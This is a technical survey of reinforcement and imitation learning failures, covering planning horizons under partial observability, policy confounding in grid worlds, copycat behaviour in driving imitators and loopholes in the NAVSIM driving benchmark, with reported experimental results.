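An example invented for this report shows what can go wrong. A machine is in either a good state or a bad one, and the two look identical. "Exploit" earns 10 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, and always leaves the machine in the bad state. "Rest" earns 4 in either state and always leaves the machine in the good one.

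If both states are equally likely, exploiting gives an average reward of 5 per step and resting gives 4. Because there is only one observation, the model has the same future after either action. In the model, exploiting forever is worth 5/(1 − γ) and resting forever is worth 4/(1 − γ), so exploiting is better at every discount factor. By this calculation, B is zero and planning ahead has no benefit.

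In the actual machine, an agent that starts with even odds and always exploits earns 5 on average at the first step and nothing after that. An agent that always rests earns 4 at every step, for a discounted total of 4/(1 − γ). Resting is better when γ exceeds 0.2, and at γ = 0.9 it earns a total of 40, compared with 5 for exploiting. The table compares the long-run reward per step that the model predicts with what the agent would actually earn.

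| Policy | Time spent in the good state | Predicted reward per step | Actual reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exploit | 0% | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Always rest | 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Exploit at random, half the time | 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Exploit at random, 30% of the time | 70% | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Alternate between the two | 50% | 4.5 | 7.0 |

The prediction is right for an agent that chooses its actions by tossing a fair coin, since this puts the machine in each state half the time. Engineers often collect their first data by letting an agent act at random like this. If they averaged the rewards for each action in those data, they would find 5 for exploiting and 4 for resting, but they couldn't tell from the averages that the reward for exploiting drops sharply once the agent does it all the time.

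In this example, an agent that sees less has to plan further ahead. An agent that can see the state can be completely short-sighted (γ = 0) and still earn the best possible average of 7 a step. It exploits in the good state, because 10 is more than 4, and rests in the bad state, because 4 is more than 0. An agent that cannot see the state and must always take the same action needs γ above 0.2 to choose correctly. If the reward for resting were only 0.5, it would need γ above 0.9, while the agent that sees the state could still use γ = 0.

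The example doesn't refute Theorem 2, because it violates the theorem's assumption that the agent's summary retains everything in its history that bears on the state. The last action reveals the state exactly, but the latest observation doesn't include it. With one observation and no memory, action variation appears to be zero, though its true value is 2, the maximum. An agent that remembered its last action would find the true value, and it could alternate and earn 7 a step. The random-problem experiment also keeps only the latest observation, so it violates the same assumption.

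The same simplification removes any reason to gather information, because an agent that forgets everything except its latest observation can't accumulate evidence over several steps, and evidence is usually useful only later. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, study agents that may make several observations, each with a penalty, before committing to a decision. To compensate for a limited horizon, they reward the agent immediately for each reduction in its uncertainty. On one large grid task, agents with this reward succeeded 66.5% of the time, against 2.5% for a planner that used only the task's own reward. Performance also held steady for discount factors from 0.9 to 1. However, the bonus can make an agent observe more than it should when the penalty for mistakes is small, as happened in one of their test problems.

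### Choosing a horizon with little data

A designer with little data has good reason to tune the planning discount factor, γ. Jiang and colleagues suggest doing so by cross-validation. The designer divides the data into, say, three parts, builds a model from two of them and finds the best policy for each candidate γ. The designer then scores those policies in a model built from the remaining part, using the evaluation discount factor, and repeats the process with each part held out in turn. In Jiang and colleagues' random problems, this method performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every amount of data, while no single fixed γ did well across all amounts. They warn that a model built from a small held-out part can look less random than the real environment, which may make short-sighted policies score too well.

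The benefit of a low γ also depends on how the data were collected. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, find that it helps most when data are scarce, spread evenly over the states, and gathered by a process that moves slowly between parts of the environment. Nearly all records of a machine that rarely fails describe normal operation, so they are not spread evenly over the states.

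In some problems the length of the planning horizon hardly matters. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) describes a partially observable maintenance problem for a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside a physical system. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.90 to 0.999 lengthened the horizon from 10 steps to 1,000 but didn't change the best action in any state. At every setting, the planner that had to infer the state kept the system in its normal condition 96–97% of the time, compared with about 99.5% for one that saw the state. Shortening the horizon would do no harm in this problem, but the designer can only know that after testing longer ones.

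When a long horizon does cause overfitting, shortening it is one of several remedies. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares this with penalties on complexity, planning that allows for some random actions, and prior probabilities based on expert knowledge. For hidden hazards, prior probabilities have an advantage over the others. An engineer who knows that one pump in ten is cracked can put that into the model even if no pump in the data has failed. Lowering γ adds no such knowledge, and it gives the failure less weight if the model does include it.

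Cross-validation can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the data, any more than a trial with too few pumps can. If the data contain no failures, cross-validation selects the discount factor that works best in a world without failures. The random problems used by Jiang and colleagues and by Lefebvre and Durand do not test this case, because all their rewards fall in a narrow range and no state is catastrophic.

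Lefebvre and Durand point out that a handful of states can push the Blackwell discount factor very high, and they suggest discount factors that vary from state to state. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao et al., 2019), the agent similarly learns how much its model's errors build up around each state and plans less far ahead where they are large. This avoids imposing one short horizon everywhere. But the agent learns those errors from experience, so if it has never met a failure, it has no data from which to learn that its model is wrong about failures.

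## How do agents come to trust a cue in place of what they cannot see?

The average rewards in the exploit-and-rest machine were right for an agent that acted at random but wrong once the agent settled on one action. Observations can mislead an agent similarly. If the agent always behaves the same way, something it can see may correlate perfectly with something it can't, and training may teach it to use the visible cue and ignore the hidden fact. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding, a correlation between observations and outcomes that exists only because the agent keeps following the same policy.

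Their everyday example is an office robot that has learned to fetch coffee and make copies. The shortest way to the coffee machine is along a corridor, so the robot enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. When something blocks the corridor, the robot takes the longer route through the printer room and comes back with copies instead of coffee. In training, being in the printer room always meant that someone wanted copies, but only because of the routes the robot chose.

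### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a small grid called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then has to travel to the far end, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. It earns +1 at the goal that matches the signal and −1 at the other, and it loses 0.1 at every step. The agent always sees its own location but sees the signal only at the start. Its input includes a stack of recent observations, so it can still look the signal up later.

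On a route of eight moves, the length shown in the paper's diagram of the task, the agent ends up with about +0.2 if it picks the right goal and −1.8 if it picks the wrong one. An agent that wanders at random has to remember the signal to choose reliably, because it can reach any square after either signal, so its position doesn't show which signal it saw.

This changes once the agent has found a shortest path to each goal. It moves up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows a separate path to each goal. From the second step on, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it can ignore the signal and still reach the right goal every time. The forgetful policy is therefore optimal. The maze has other equally short routes, and this works only if the two the agent settles on do not overlap.

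For the test, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. The agent could have made the same moves in the original maze, so the ice only puts it on a path it doesn't normally take. But an agent that uses its location to choose a goal now heads for the wrong goal. If the ice moves it to the other path on every run, it does worse than an agent that picks a goal at random.

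A longer planning horizon would not prevent this. On the usual paths, location predicts every later reward just as well as the signal does, so remembering the signal helps an agent with γ = 1 no more than it helps an agent with γ = 0.9.

The incentive to remember can be weak. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent strays onto the other path in one training run out of 100. Remembering the signal raises its reward by 2 in that run (+1 instead of −1) and changes nothing in the others, so memory adds an average of 0.02 per run. If the wrong goal carried a penalty of 100, memory would add about 1 per run. But if no training run ever leaves the usual paths, memory adds nothing, and the size of the penalty doesn't affect what the agent learns.

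### Seen at a place and put at a place

Suau and colleagues define a state representation, Φ, as a rule that keeps some of a state's variables and drops the rest. Because the maze hides the signal after the first step, they define the state s as the agent's full history of locations, signals and actions. One possible representation keeps the first signal and the current location, and another keeps only the current location.

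A representation is Markov if all the states that it groups together give the same reward for each action and the same probabilities for the next group. In symbols, for all states s and s′ and every action a,

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)  and  Σₓ T(s, a, x) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a),

where R is the reward, T is the transition probability, and the sum runs over every state x with Φ(x) = Φ(s′). In the maze, the signal and the location together form a Markov representation. Location alone does not, because the green goal is worth +1 after one signal and −1 after the other.

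A π-Markov representation, where π is a policy, has to meet these conditions only on the agent's usual runs:

R(s, a) = R^π(Φ(s), a)  and  Σₓ T(s, a, x) = Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a),

for states s and s′ that the agent visits under π and actions that π sometimes takes there. The sum now covers only visited states. Under the two-path policy, location alone passes this weaker test from the second step on, because the agent never reaches the green goal after a purple signal. An agent that never moves needs no variables at all, since each step is the same as the last.

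The difference between the two definitions comes down to whether one sees the agent at a place or puts it there. Causal inference has a symbol for putting, the do-operator. If an observer sees an agent with the two-path policy at the green goal, the signal must have been green, and the reward is +1. The expression do(location = green goal) means that someone sets the agent's location to the green goal whatever the signal was. The reward could then be +1 or −1, and it averages zero if both signals are equally likely. A policy confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

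R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the probabilities of the next group differ in the same way. Suau and colleagues prove that a π-Markov representation never needs more variables than a minimal Markov one. They also prove that whenever it manages with only some of the variables in a minimal Markov one, the policy confounds it.

The cue can also be something the task doesn't require. In another of their examples, an agent walks a fixed route around penalty squares and sees both its location and the number of steps so far. It needs only its location, but if it always takes the same route, the step count predicts its location perfectly, so it could choose every move from the count alone. After a single delay, the count would no longer match its location, and the agent would go wrong.

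An agent may not need observations on its usual runs. In a physical experiment for *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025), an agent learned to increase the drag in a flow of fluid. The researchers then replayed its recorded actions without observations, and the average change in drag was about the same as when the agent had reacted live. They had carefully matched the starting conditions, so the result doesn't show that the agent could do without observations when conditions change.

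### Which agents form the habit

Suau and colleagues trained agents with two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from runs of the agent's current policy. DQN is off-policy and learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes runs of earlier policies. The researchers ran each experiment with ten random seeds in three grid worlds, and tested the agents in altered versions that forced them off their usual path.

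| Grid world | What the agent should use | Cue it can use instead | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The signal shown at the start | Its location | Ice moves it to the other path |
| Key2Door | Whether it has picked up the key | Its location | It starts near the door, without the key |
| Diversion | Its row and its column | Its column alone | A diversion forces it into the other row |

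In Key2Door, the agent has to pick up a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Its observations do not show whether it has the key. In training it always starts near the key, so it already has the key by the time it approaches the door.

PPO agents' test scores rose at first in all three worlds, then fell as the agents committed to one path. DQN agents with a buffer of 100,000 experiences performed optimally in the original and altered worlds, even long after they had settled on a policy. When Suau and colleagues cut the buffer to 10,000 experiences in the Frozen T-Maze, DQN's test scores fell too. A full buffer discards its oldest experiences first, so a small one soon holds only runs from recent, nearly identical policies.

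To check that the agents were ignoring the signal, Suau and colleagues fed PPO agents the same stack of observations twice, with the signal switched the second time, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. At the start of training, the switch changed them very little. After 10,000 steps, it changed them a great deal at the top right of the maze, near the goals. The effect there was weaker at 30,000 steps and gone by 100,000, when the signal influenced only the first move. The agents had learned to use the signal near the goals and then stopped using it there, although it was still in their input.

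An agent can forget in this way only if it can group states together. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for every possible history cannot drop a variable, but such tables are impractical for large problems. Neural networks can handle large problems because they treat similar inputs alike, which also lets them ignore a variable that has stopped mattering on the agent's usual path.

### When random actions are not enough

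More varied experience should weaken the habit, and it did in the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, but not in Key2Door. DQN explores by choosing a random action with some probability, which normally fell to zero after 20,000 steps in these experiments. When Suau and colleagues kept it at 0.1, DQN agents with the small buffer could still cope with the ice. When they replaced 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones, its test scores in the Frozen T-Maze no longer fell after it had settled on a policy.

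*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), a follow-up that uses a slightly different corridor, offers a likely explanation. An agent that makes the best move 80% of the time has the key on 99.7% of its visits to the square next to the door. Even an agent that moves at random has it 83% of the time. Random moves rarely take an agent all the way down the corridor without passing the key, so the agent seldom gets the experience it needs to learn why the key matters. Starting some training runs near the door would provide that experience every time, but the designer would have to know in advance that the agent lacked it.

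Random exploration can be dangerous for a physical system, and too much noise changes which policy is best. For example, an agent that might stumble should walk further from the edge of a cliff than one that never stumbles.

### What hidden state adds

Policy confounding can occur even in fully observable environments. In Diversion, which is fully observable, the agent sees its row and column at every step, but after learning a path along the top row, it ignores the row. In the 2025 version of Key2Door, the agent can see whether it has the key, but some agents still learned to disregard that information.

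Policy confounding weakens the earlier diagnostic test, in which harm that persists after retraining with the true state is evidence of a problem with the score or the horizon. An agent can see everything and have the right score and horizon but still fail, because its training never gave it a reason to use part of what it saw. Engineers could rule this out by also testing the agent from unusual starting points.

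Hidden state makes the problem worse because the agent also needs memory. In Diversion, the agent only has to look at its row, which it can still see after leaving its usual path. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent has to remember the signal from the first step to the last. If it has already forgotten the signal when the ice moves it, it cannot recover the signal from anything it sees later. Training on narrow experience can remove this memory because remembering the signal earns no extra reward on the usual paths.

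An air-hockey robot shows that memory can matter much more when tracking fails than on ordinary runs. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) compares a policy that had memory with a memoryless one trained by PPO. With continuous tracking, the policy with memory saved 99.6% of shots and the memoryless one saved 90.7%. When tracking failed for 400 milliseconds, they saved 96.9% and 33.3%. The policies differed in other ways too, so the paper also tests the first policy with its memory erased at the moment tracking failed. Its save rate fell from 96.0% to 50.2%, which indicates that much of the difference came from memory. Training only with continuous tracking would reward an agent much less for developing that memory.

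Hidden state can also create misleading correlations when agents learn from short segments of their history, as they often do. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the omitted history may have influenced both the agent's actions and its later rewards. An action can then look good because of something that happened before the segment began. This confounding can occur even if the agent hasn't settled into a routine.

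### How the advantage function weakens the habit

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau argues that the advantage function, a standard part of many learning algorithms, already counteracts policy confounding. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy directly to make successful actions more likely. They weight each action in a batch of experience. The weight can be the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the total discounted reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. It can also be the advantage, which is the Q-value minus V(s), the average value of state s. Designers usually choose the advantage because it makes the updates less noisy.

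If the agent's representation groups several states together, V is an average over all of them, weighted by how often the agent visits each one. Suau proves that the advantage is then

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

P(s, a | Φ(s)) is how often this state and action occur together, as a share of all state-action pairs in the same group. Q̃ is the average value of the other pairs. The first factor shrinks the weight of a pair the agent meets very often and barely changes the weight of a rare one.

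Suau calculates values in Key2Door for an agent that is next to the door and looks only at its location. The Q-value of moving right is always 1 with the key and 0 without it, but the advantages change as the agent gets better at the task.

| Chance of making the best move | Chance of having the key by the door | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
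| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Training an agent on Q-values pushes it at full strength towards "move right by the door" each time it arrives with the key, however routine that move has become. When it moves right without the key, the update has zero weight, so the policy doesn't change. With advantages, the routine case has almost no effect on a skilled agent, but the rare mistake of moving right without the key has a strong effect.

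With unlimited data, both kinds of weight would lead to the same update on average. They differ in practice because real batches are small. For a given location, every sample in a batch may come from runs in which the agent had the key, and weighting by Q-values then strengthens the habit because no other samples counteract it.

Suau trained agents in the same three grid worlds with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, again with ten seeds. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered worlds, while agents trained on Q-values did badly in the altered ones. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

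These results seem to conflict with the earlier paper, in which PPO failed although it used advantages by default. Suau suspects the cause is a routine implementation step. Most versions of PPO normalise the advantages in each batch, which removes the difference in scale between common and rare cases. When Suau turned normalisation on in Key2Door, the agents could no longer cope with the altered start. Whether the agent keeps checking for the key may therefore depend on a setting that most users never think about.

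In the Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages also kept taking varied routes, while the Q-value agents settled on one path for each signal. Part of the benefit may therefore come from more varied experience, since the advantage can't give weight to a case that never occurs in training. Suau notes that the proof assumes Q-values measured at least partly from actual runs. The formula would no longer hold if a network with the same blind spot estimated them. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks and doesn't claim that advantages guarantee a sound representation.

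### Evidence beyond grid worlds

Neither paper shows how often policy confounding occurs in realistic systems. Suau and colleagues say the question is beyond the scope of *Bad Habits* and that they built their grid worlds to make the effect easy to see. They also reinterpret some earlier findings as cases of it. For example, agents can score well on Atari games by memorising sequences of actions, because the games unfold the same way every time. Other game-playing agents have relied on the timer or on background clouds that happened to track their progress.

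Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained racing drones with PPO and examined why those trained on a single track fail on others. They added an extra gate exactly on the path that one drone already flew, so it had no need to change course. The drone passed through the gate and then crashed. Another drone turned right at the start of an unfamiliar track, as its training track had required, and crashed. The drones received the positions of the next two gates, so they had the information they needed.

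Agents trained on a single track succeeded 0.0% of the time on unseen tracks. An agent trained on a constantly changing set of generated tracks succeeded 69.8% of the time and was only 14.5% slower than single-track agents on the tracks those agents had trained on. The kind of variety mattered, as in Key2Door. When Green and colleagues placed the training gates at random instead of along smooth, flyable curves, the agent's combined score for speed and success fell by half. Giving the agent memory did not help, probably because its observations already contained the information it needed.

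The drone results fit policy confounding but do not isolate it. Suau and colleagues changed only the agent's path through a familiar environment, whereas most of the drone tests used new tracks. The test with an extra gate comes closest, but it also gave the drone a combination of gate positions it had never seen, which alone might have caused the crash.

Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, found a habit much like using the step count in place of location. They tested simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one task, the robot must pick up and put down a cube a set number of times, from one to five, then press a button. The scene looks much the same before each repetition, so the robot has to remember how many it has done. Its memory holds 32 time-stamped images, spaced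 evenly over the run so far.

Two five-second pauses cut the robot's successes from 47 to 16 out of 50, although nothing in the scene changed while it waited. In nearly all the failures, it pressed the button too early. It succeeded in all 16 runs that needed only one repetition and failed all 34 that needed more. When Zhang and An kept the pauses but left the images from them out of memory and stopped the time stamps from advancing, success returned almost to its original level. The damage therefore came from how the memory recorded the pauses. Speeding up the time stamps by half, without any pause, also made the robot stop early, while slowing them down made it do extra repetitions.

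In the training demonstrations for this task, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions 89% of the time. But the robot learned by imitating those demonstrations, so the steady pace came from the demonstrators, not from the robot's own policy. Its reliance on elapsed time therefore isn't policy confounding in the strict sense, and neither is the tendency of some driving systems to copy their own past actions.

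Retraining the robot on demonstrations with added pauses did not solve this problem. In Zhang and An's cube task, pauses then did no further harm, but only because the robot had become much worse at counting even without them. Zhang and An suggest that its counting had depended on elapsed time and that the new training removed this cue without replacing it. Deleting the time stamps also failed, because the images from a pause still filled part of the memory.

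Changing the memory itself worked better. When the world returned to an earlier state, Zhang and An collapsed the images from that stretch into one, which recovered half or more of the lost successes without retraining. The method sometimes discards a real repetition, because putting the cube down and reaching for it again also returns the world to an earlier state. It also relies on information from the simulator, such as the exact force on the arm, that a real robot would have to estimate. Zhang and An scripted all the interruptions, so their results do not show how often a robot at work would mistake an interruption for progress.

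## Do driving systems learn to copy their own motion instead of watching the road?

Zhang and An's robot arm learned to rely on elapsed time because its demonstrators moved at a steady pace. Many driving systems also learn by imitation, from recordings of human drivers or of expert software. In these recordings, the driver nearly always does the same thing from one moment to the next. A system can therefore match the recordings closely by repeating its last action, without responding to the road.

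### Why imitators look at past frames

Imitation learning trains an agent to reproduce an expert's actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a driving system learns to predict what the driver did from what the sensors recorded. It receives no reward for arriving safely. Training scores each action separately, regardless of what follows from it, so the system in effect has the shortest possible planning horizon.

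A single camera image omits much of the state. It shows where the car ahead is but not how fast that car is going, and it doesn't show a cyclist who has just passed behind a van. Engineers therefore often give the system earlier frames as well. If the gap to the car ahead shrinks from 20 metres to 19.5 between two images taken 0.1 seconds apart, it is closing at 5 metres per second.

The same two images also show how the system's own car moved. If the trees and lane markings have not shifted, the car was standing still, so the driver was probably braking. Wen, Lin and colleagues explain in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) that a network can recover the driver's previous action from the images and use it to predict the next action.

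They note that several earlier teams had seen imitators do worse with past frames than with the latest frame alone. Yet the imitators with past frames better predicted expert actions in recordings they had not trained on. Ordinary overfitting would have made those predictions worse.

### Right 99 times out of 100

Wen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car waiting at a red light. Suppose the driver in a 100-frame recording is already braking when it starts, brakes for the first 60 frames, and presses the throttle for the last 40. A rule that repeats the driver's previous action is right in 99 frames and wrong only in frame 61, when the driver sets off. A system that acts on the light but misreads it in two frames is right in 98.

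On the road, the ranking reverses. The system that watches the light sets off when it turns green, perhaps a frame or two late. The copying system never sets off, because it is already braking and repeats that action. In the recording, the previous action was always the human driver's, so the copying rule was correct again by frame 62. When the system drives, the previous action is its own, and nothing corrects it. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the rule would still be right 99% of the time in them.

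Testing on a recording is open-loop, meaning the system's actions do not change what it observes next. In a closed-loop test they do, as they would on the road. Closed-loop tests also expose a wider weakness of behavioural cloning, which is that a small error takes the car somewhere the expert never went, where the system has no examples to follow and tends to make larger errors.

### From causal confusion to the copycat problem

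In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described the general fault, in which an imitator treats something that merely accompanied the expert's actions in the demonstrations as their cause. They induced it in experiments by adding the previous action to the imitator's input. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues studied the driving version, known as the inertia problem, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019).

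Wen and colleagues called it the copycat problem, and *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) treats the two names as one phenomenon. In its example, a pedestrian steps into view. The expert brakes at once, but the copying system brakes late or not at all. Copying its own past motion can therefore make a car fail to stop for a person as well as fail to start at a green light.

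To measure copying, Wen and colleagues trained systems to imitate an expert on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, this network predicted the imitator's actions more accurately than the expert's. Its error for the imitator was about an eighth of its error for the expert in Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, and less than a third in HalfCheetah, a running task. Imitators whose actions were more predictable also tended to earn less reward. One walking figure fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some running figures never started to move.

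When the agents could see joint positions but not speeds, adding the previous frame still raised the reward in five of the six tasks. In the walking task, the reward rose from 363 to 592, though the expert earned 2,428. Removing past frames would prevent copying but also discard information the agent needs.

Wen and colleagues instead tried to remove only the part of the history that encourages copying. One network compresses the frames into features, and a second uses the features to choose the next action. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the features, and training rewards the first network when those predictions are wrong.

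On its own, this training would also make the first network destroy useful information, since the previous and next actions are usually the same. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action. In the traffic-light recording, the next action alone lets the adversary predict the previous one in nearly every frame, so the first network would not benefit from hiding what the two actions share. It is instead rewarded for hiding the previous action where the two differ, as in frame 61, where copying fails. A further penalty discourages the first network from passing on more information than necessary.

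With both parts, the reward in the walking task rose to 1,296. In Hopper, it rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. The adversary alone raised the agent's reward in Hopper to 683, but also made its error in predicting the expert's actions on test recordings about ten times larger. Choosing between the agents with and without the adversary by this open-loop error would therefore have favored the one with the lower reward.

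An imitator can do better still if it is allowed to act and the expert is asked what to do in the situations it reaches. DAGGER, an established method that does this, scored 2,170 in the walking task with 1,000 such queries. Wen and colleagues' method needs only recordings, which matters where a half-trained imitator could hurt someone, but they report no significant improvement yet on tasks with camera images.

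Chuang and colleagues developed a method for images that trains a memory module on past frames to predict how the action will change, instead of the action itself. In the traffic-light recording, the change is zero in 99 frames, and knowing that the car was braking hardly helps to predict when the action will change, so the module has to rely on possible causes in the scene. A second network then combines the module's features with the latest image to choose the action. They report that the method outperformed earlier remedies in CARLA, a driving simulator.

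### High scores without a camera

Most driving systems receive their own speed directly, so they don't need past frames to determine how they have been moving. Researchers call this input the ego status, and it often includes acceleration and the current navigation command, such as "turn left".

For years, many researchers tested planners on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, by measuring how far the planned path lay from the one the human driver took. About three quarters of its scenes involve driving straight ahead. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues showed in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* that a simple network without any camera could compete with full driving systems. It used the ego status and the car's past path. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) then got high scores without the past path, in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop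 End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*

A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, is meant to close this loophole. It leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, and it doesn't score planners on their distance from the human path. In the first version, NAVSIMv1, the planner sees one moment of a real drive and outputs a fixed path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score combines progress, comfort and safety margins, and it drops sharply for at-fault collisions or leaving the drivable area. A simple network given only the ego status scores 66.4 out of 100, while leading camera-based planners score about 94.

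This gap seemed to show that a planner must watch the road to score well. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested whether that includes watching the traffic. They replaced the live camera input of DrivoR, a leading planner, with stored features from earlier drives through the same place.

For each test scene, their version retrieves up to ten memories recorded within 20 metres of the car's position, each from a different drive. Most of those drives took place several weeks before or after the test scene. A small network adjusts each memory for its camera position and compresses it, which removes some information about the vehicles and people present at the time. The memories can show the road layout, a crosswalk or how busy a junction tends to be, but not whether the light is red now or whether someone is crossing.

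The memory version scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1. DrivoR scored 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories, so memories recovered about seven eighths of the points DrivoR lost without cameras. They helped almost as much on NAVSIMv2, which adds reactive traffic and a second round of four-second tests from shifted starting points.

Löwens and colleagues checked other explanations for these scores. When they replaced the memories with a detailed map, the score on NAVSIMv1 was 86.6, so most of the benefit probably comes from knowing the road layout. They also tested whether camera-based planners do well because they have memorised the test locations. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested it only there, its score on NAVSIMv2 rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7, which is evidence against this.

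### What a four-second test leaves out

The ego status in a NAVSIM scene comes from a human driver who could see the road. If the light ahead was red, the driver may already have been braking when the test began. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second each second covers 24 metres in four seconds and ends at 2 metres per second. A planner that just continues the braking will nearly stop at the light without detecting it.

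Löwens and colleagues found this pattern in scenes where the memory version stopped for a red light or a crosswalk. In most of them, the ego status already showed braking, and the memory led the planner to keep braking. The planner was using the human driver's reaction to the light or crosswalk. Over a longer test, copying the car's past motion could leave it standing at a green light, as in the traffic-light example.

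The memory version also drove more slowly, especially where its memories suggested heavy traffic. The test lasts only four seconds, so a slower car meets fewer other road users. If neither car detects a van blocking the road 35 metres ahead, one that covers 40 metres hits it, while one that covers 30 passes because, as in the short pump trials, the test ends before the harm occurs. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell only from 99.0 to 98.3, while progress fell from 90.0 to 86.0.

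### The same planner in closed loop

Löwens and colleagues repeated the comparison on three closed-loop simulators. The tests use different scales, so the table should be read across each row.

| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIMv2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
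| RealEngine, closed loop with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| RealEngine, two copies of the planner interacting | 63.9 | 43.4 | 51.9 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| Bench2Drive, routes completed successfully | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| HUGSIM-nuScenes | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |

RealEngine gives the cleanest comparison because its basic open-loop and closed-loop tests use the same NAVSIM scenes and the same short time window. The memory version scored slightly higher than the camera version in open loop but 15.9 points lower in closed loop. In closed loop, the planner receives the human driver's speed and acceleration only at the first step. After that, it receives the values produced by its own actions.

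When the simulator added road users who were not in the original recording, the gap grew to 25.7 points, and the memory version scored below even the planner with neither cameras nor memories. The samples are small (14 basic scenes and 21 with added road users), but most of the extra loss came from the collision-related parts of the score, as one would expect from a planner that cannot detect traffic.

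Bench2Drive runs in the CARLA simulator and has 220 routes built around interactions with other road users. The car starts every route standing still, so its initial speed provides no clue about what lies ahead. Replacing cameras with memories cut the driving score from 61.0 to 34.7. On routes involving pedestrians and cyclists, the success rate fell from 36.7% to 3.3%. The memory version still completed all five routes in which a vehicle merges from a slip road, because it only had to slow down before the merge every time.

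A closed-loop test is not necessarily demanding. The HUGSIM episodes lasted up to 56 seconds, but memories lowered the planner's score by only 4.2 points. Löwens and colleagues suggest that the scenarios were too simple, since all 87 came from 12 mostly straight routes. They recommend that benchmarks add road users that the planner must react to.

### From a benchmark to a car on the road

*Driving on Memory* shows that a planner can score highly on NAVSIM without reacting to current traffic. Löwens and colleagues trained the memory version as a separate system that works without live images, so its score does not show that the top-ranked NAVSIM planners ignore traffic. DrivoR with cameras scored about the same as the memory version on NAVSIM but did much better when RealEngine added road users, so it must have made some use of its camera images.

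The audit gives even less information about commercial cars. Löwens and colleagues tested a research planner on public benchmarks, and a car on sale may have other sensors, hand-written safety rules and training that includes closed-loop simulation. None of the experiments in this section tested a system on a public road. A manufacturer could check its own software by staging situations in which copying the car's recent motion would be a mistake, such as a pedestrian stepping out while the car is speeding up. Accident investigations also provide evidence, because they reconstruct what a particular car detected and did.

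### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Another way to test a planner is to keep its cameras on and give it a false speed. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this with VAD, a widely used research system, in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*. Setting the speed reading to zero lowered VAD's driving score on Bench2Drive from 44.35 to 14.63, while halving the reading lowered the score only to 41.22. Some loss is reasonable, because even a driver who watches the road needs to know the car's speed to judge when to brake. The test therefore measures how much a system relies on its speed reading, but it can't distinguish proper use from copying.

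Tang, Feng and colleagues blame the design of such systems, which mix the ego status into the scene representation early. Their system, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One builds its scene representation from the cameras alone, and the other also uses the ego status. Each branch produces a plan, and a final module combines the two plans using features from the camera-only branch.

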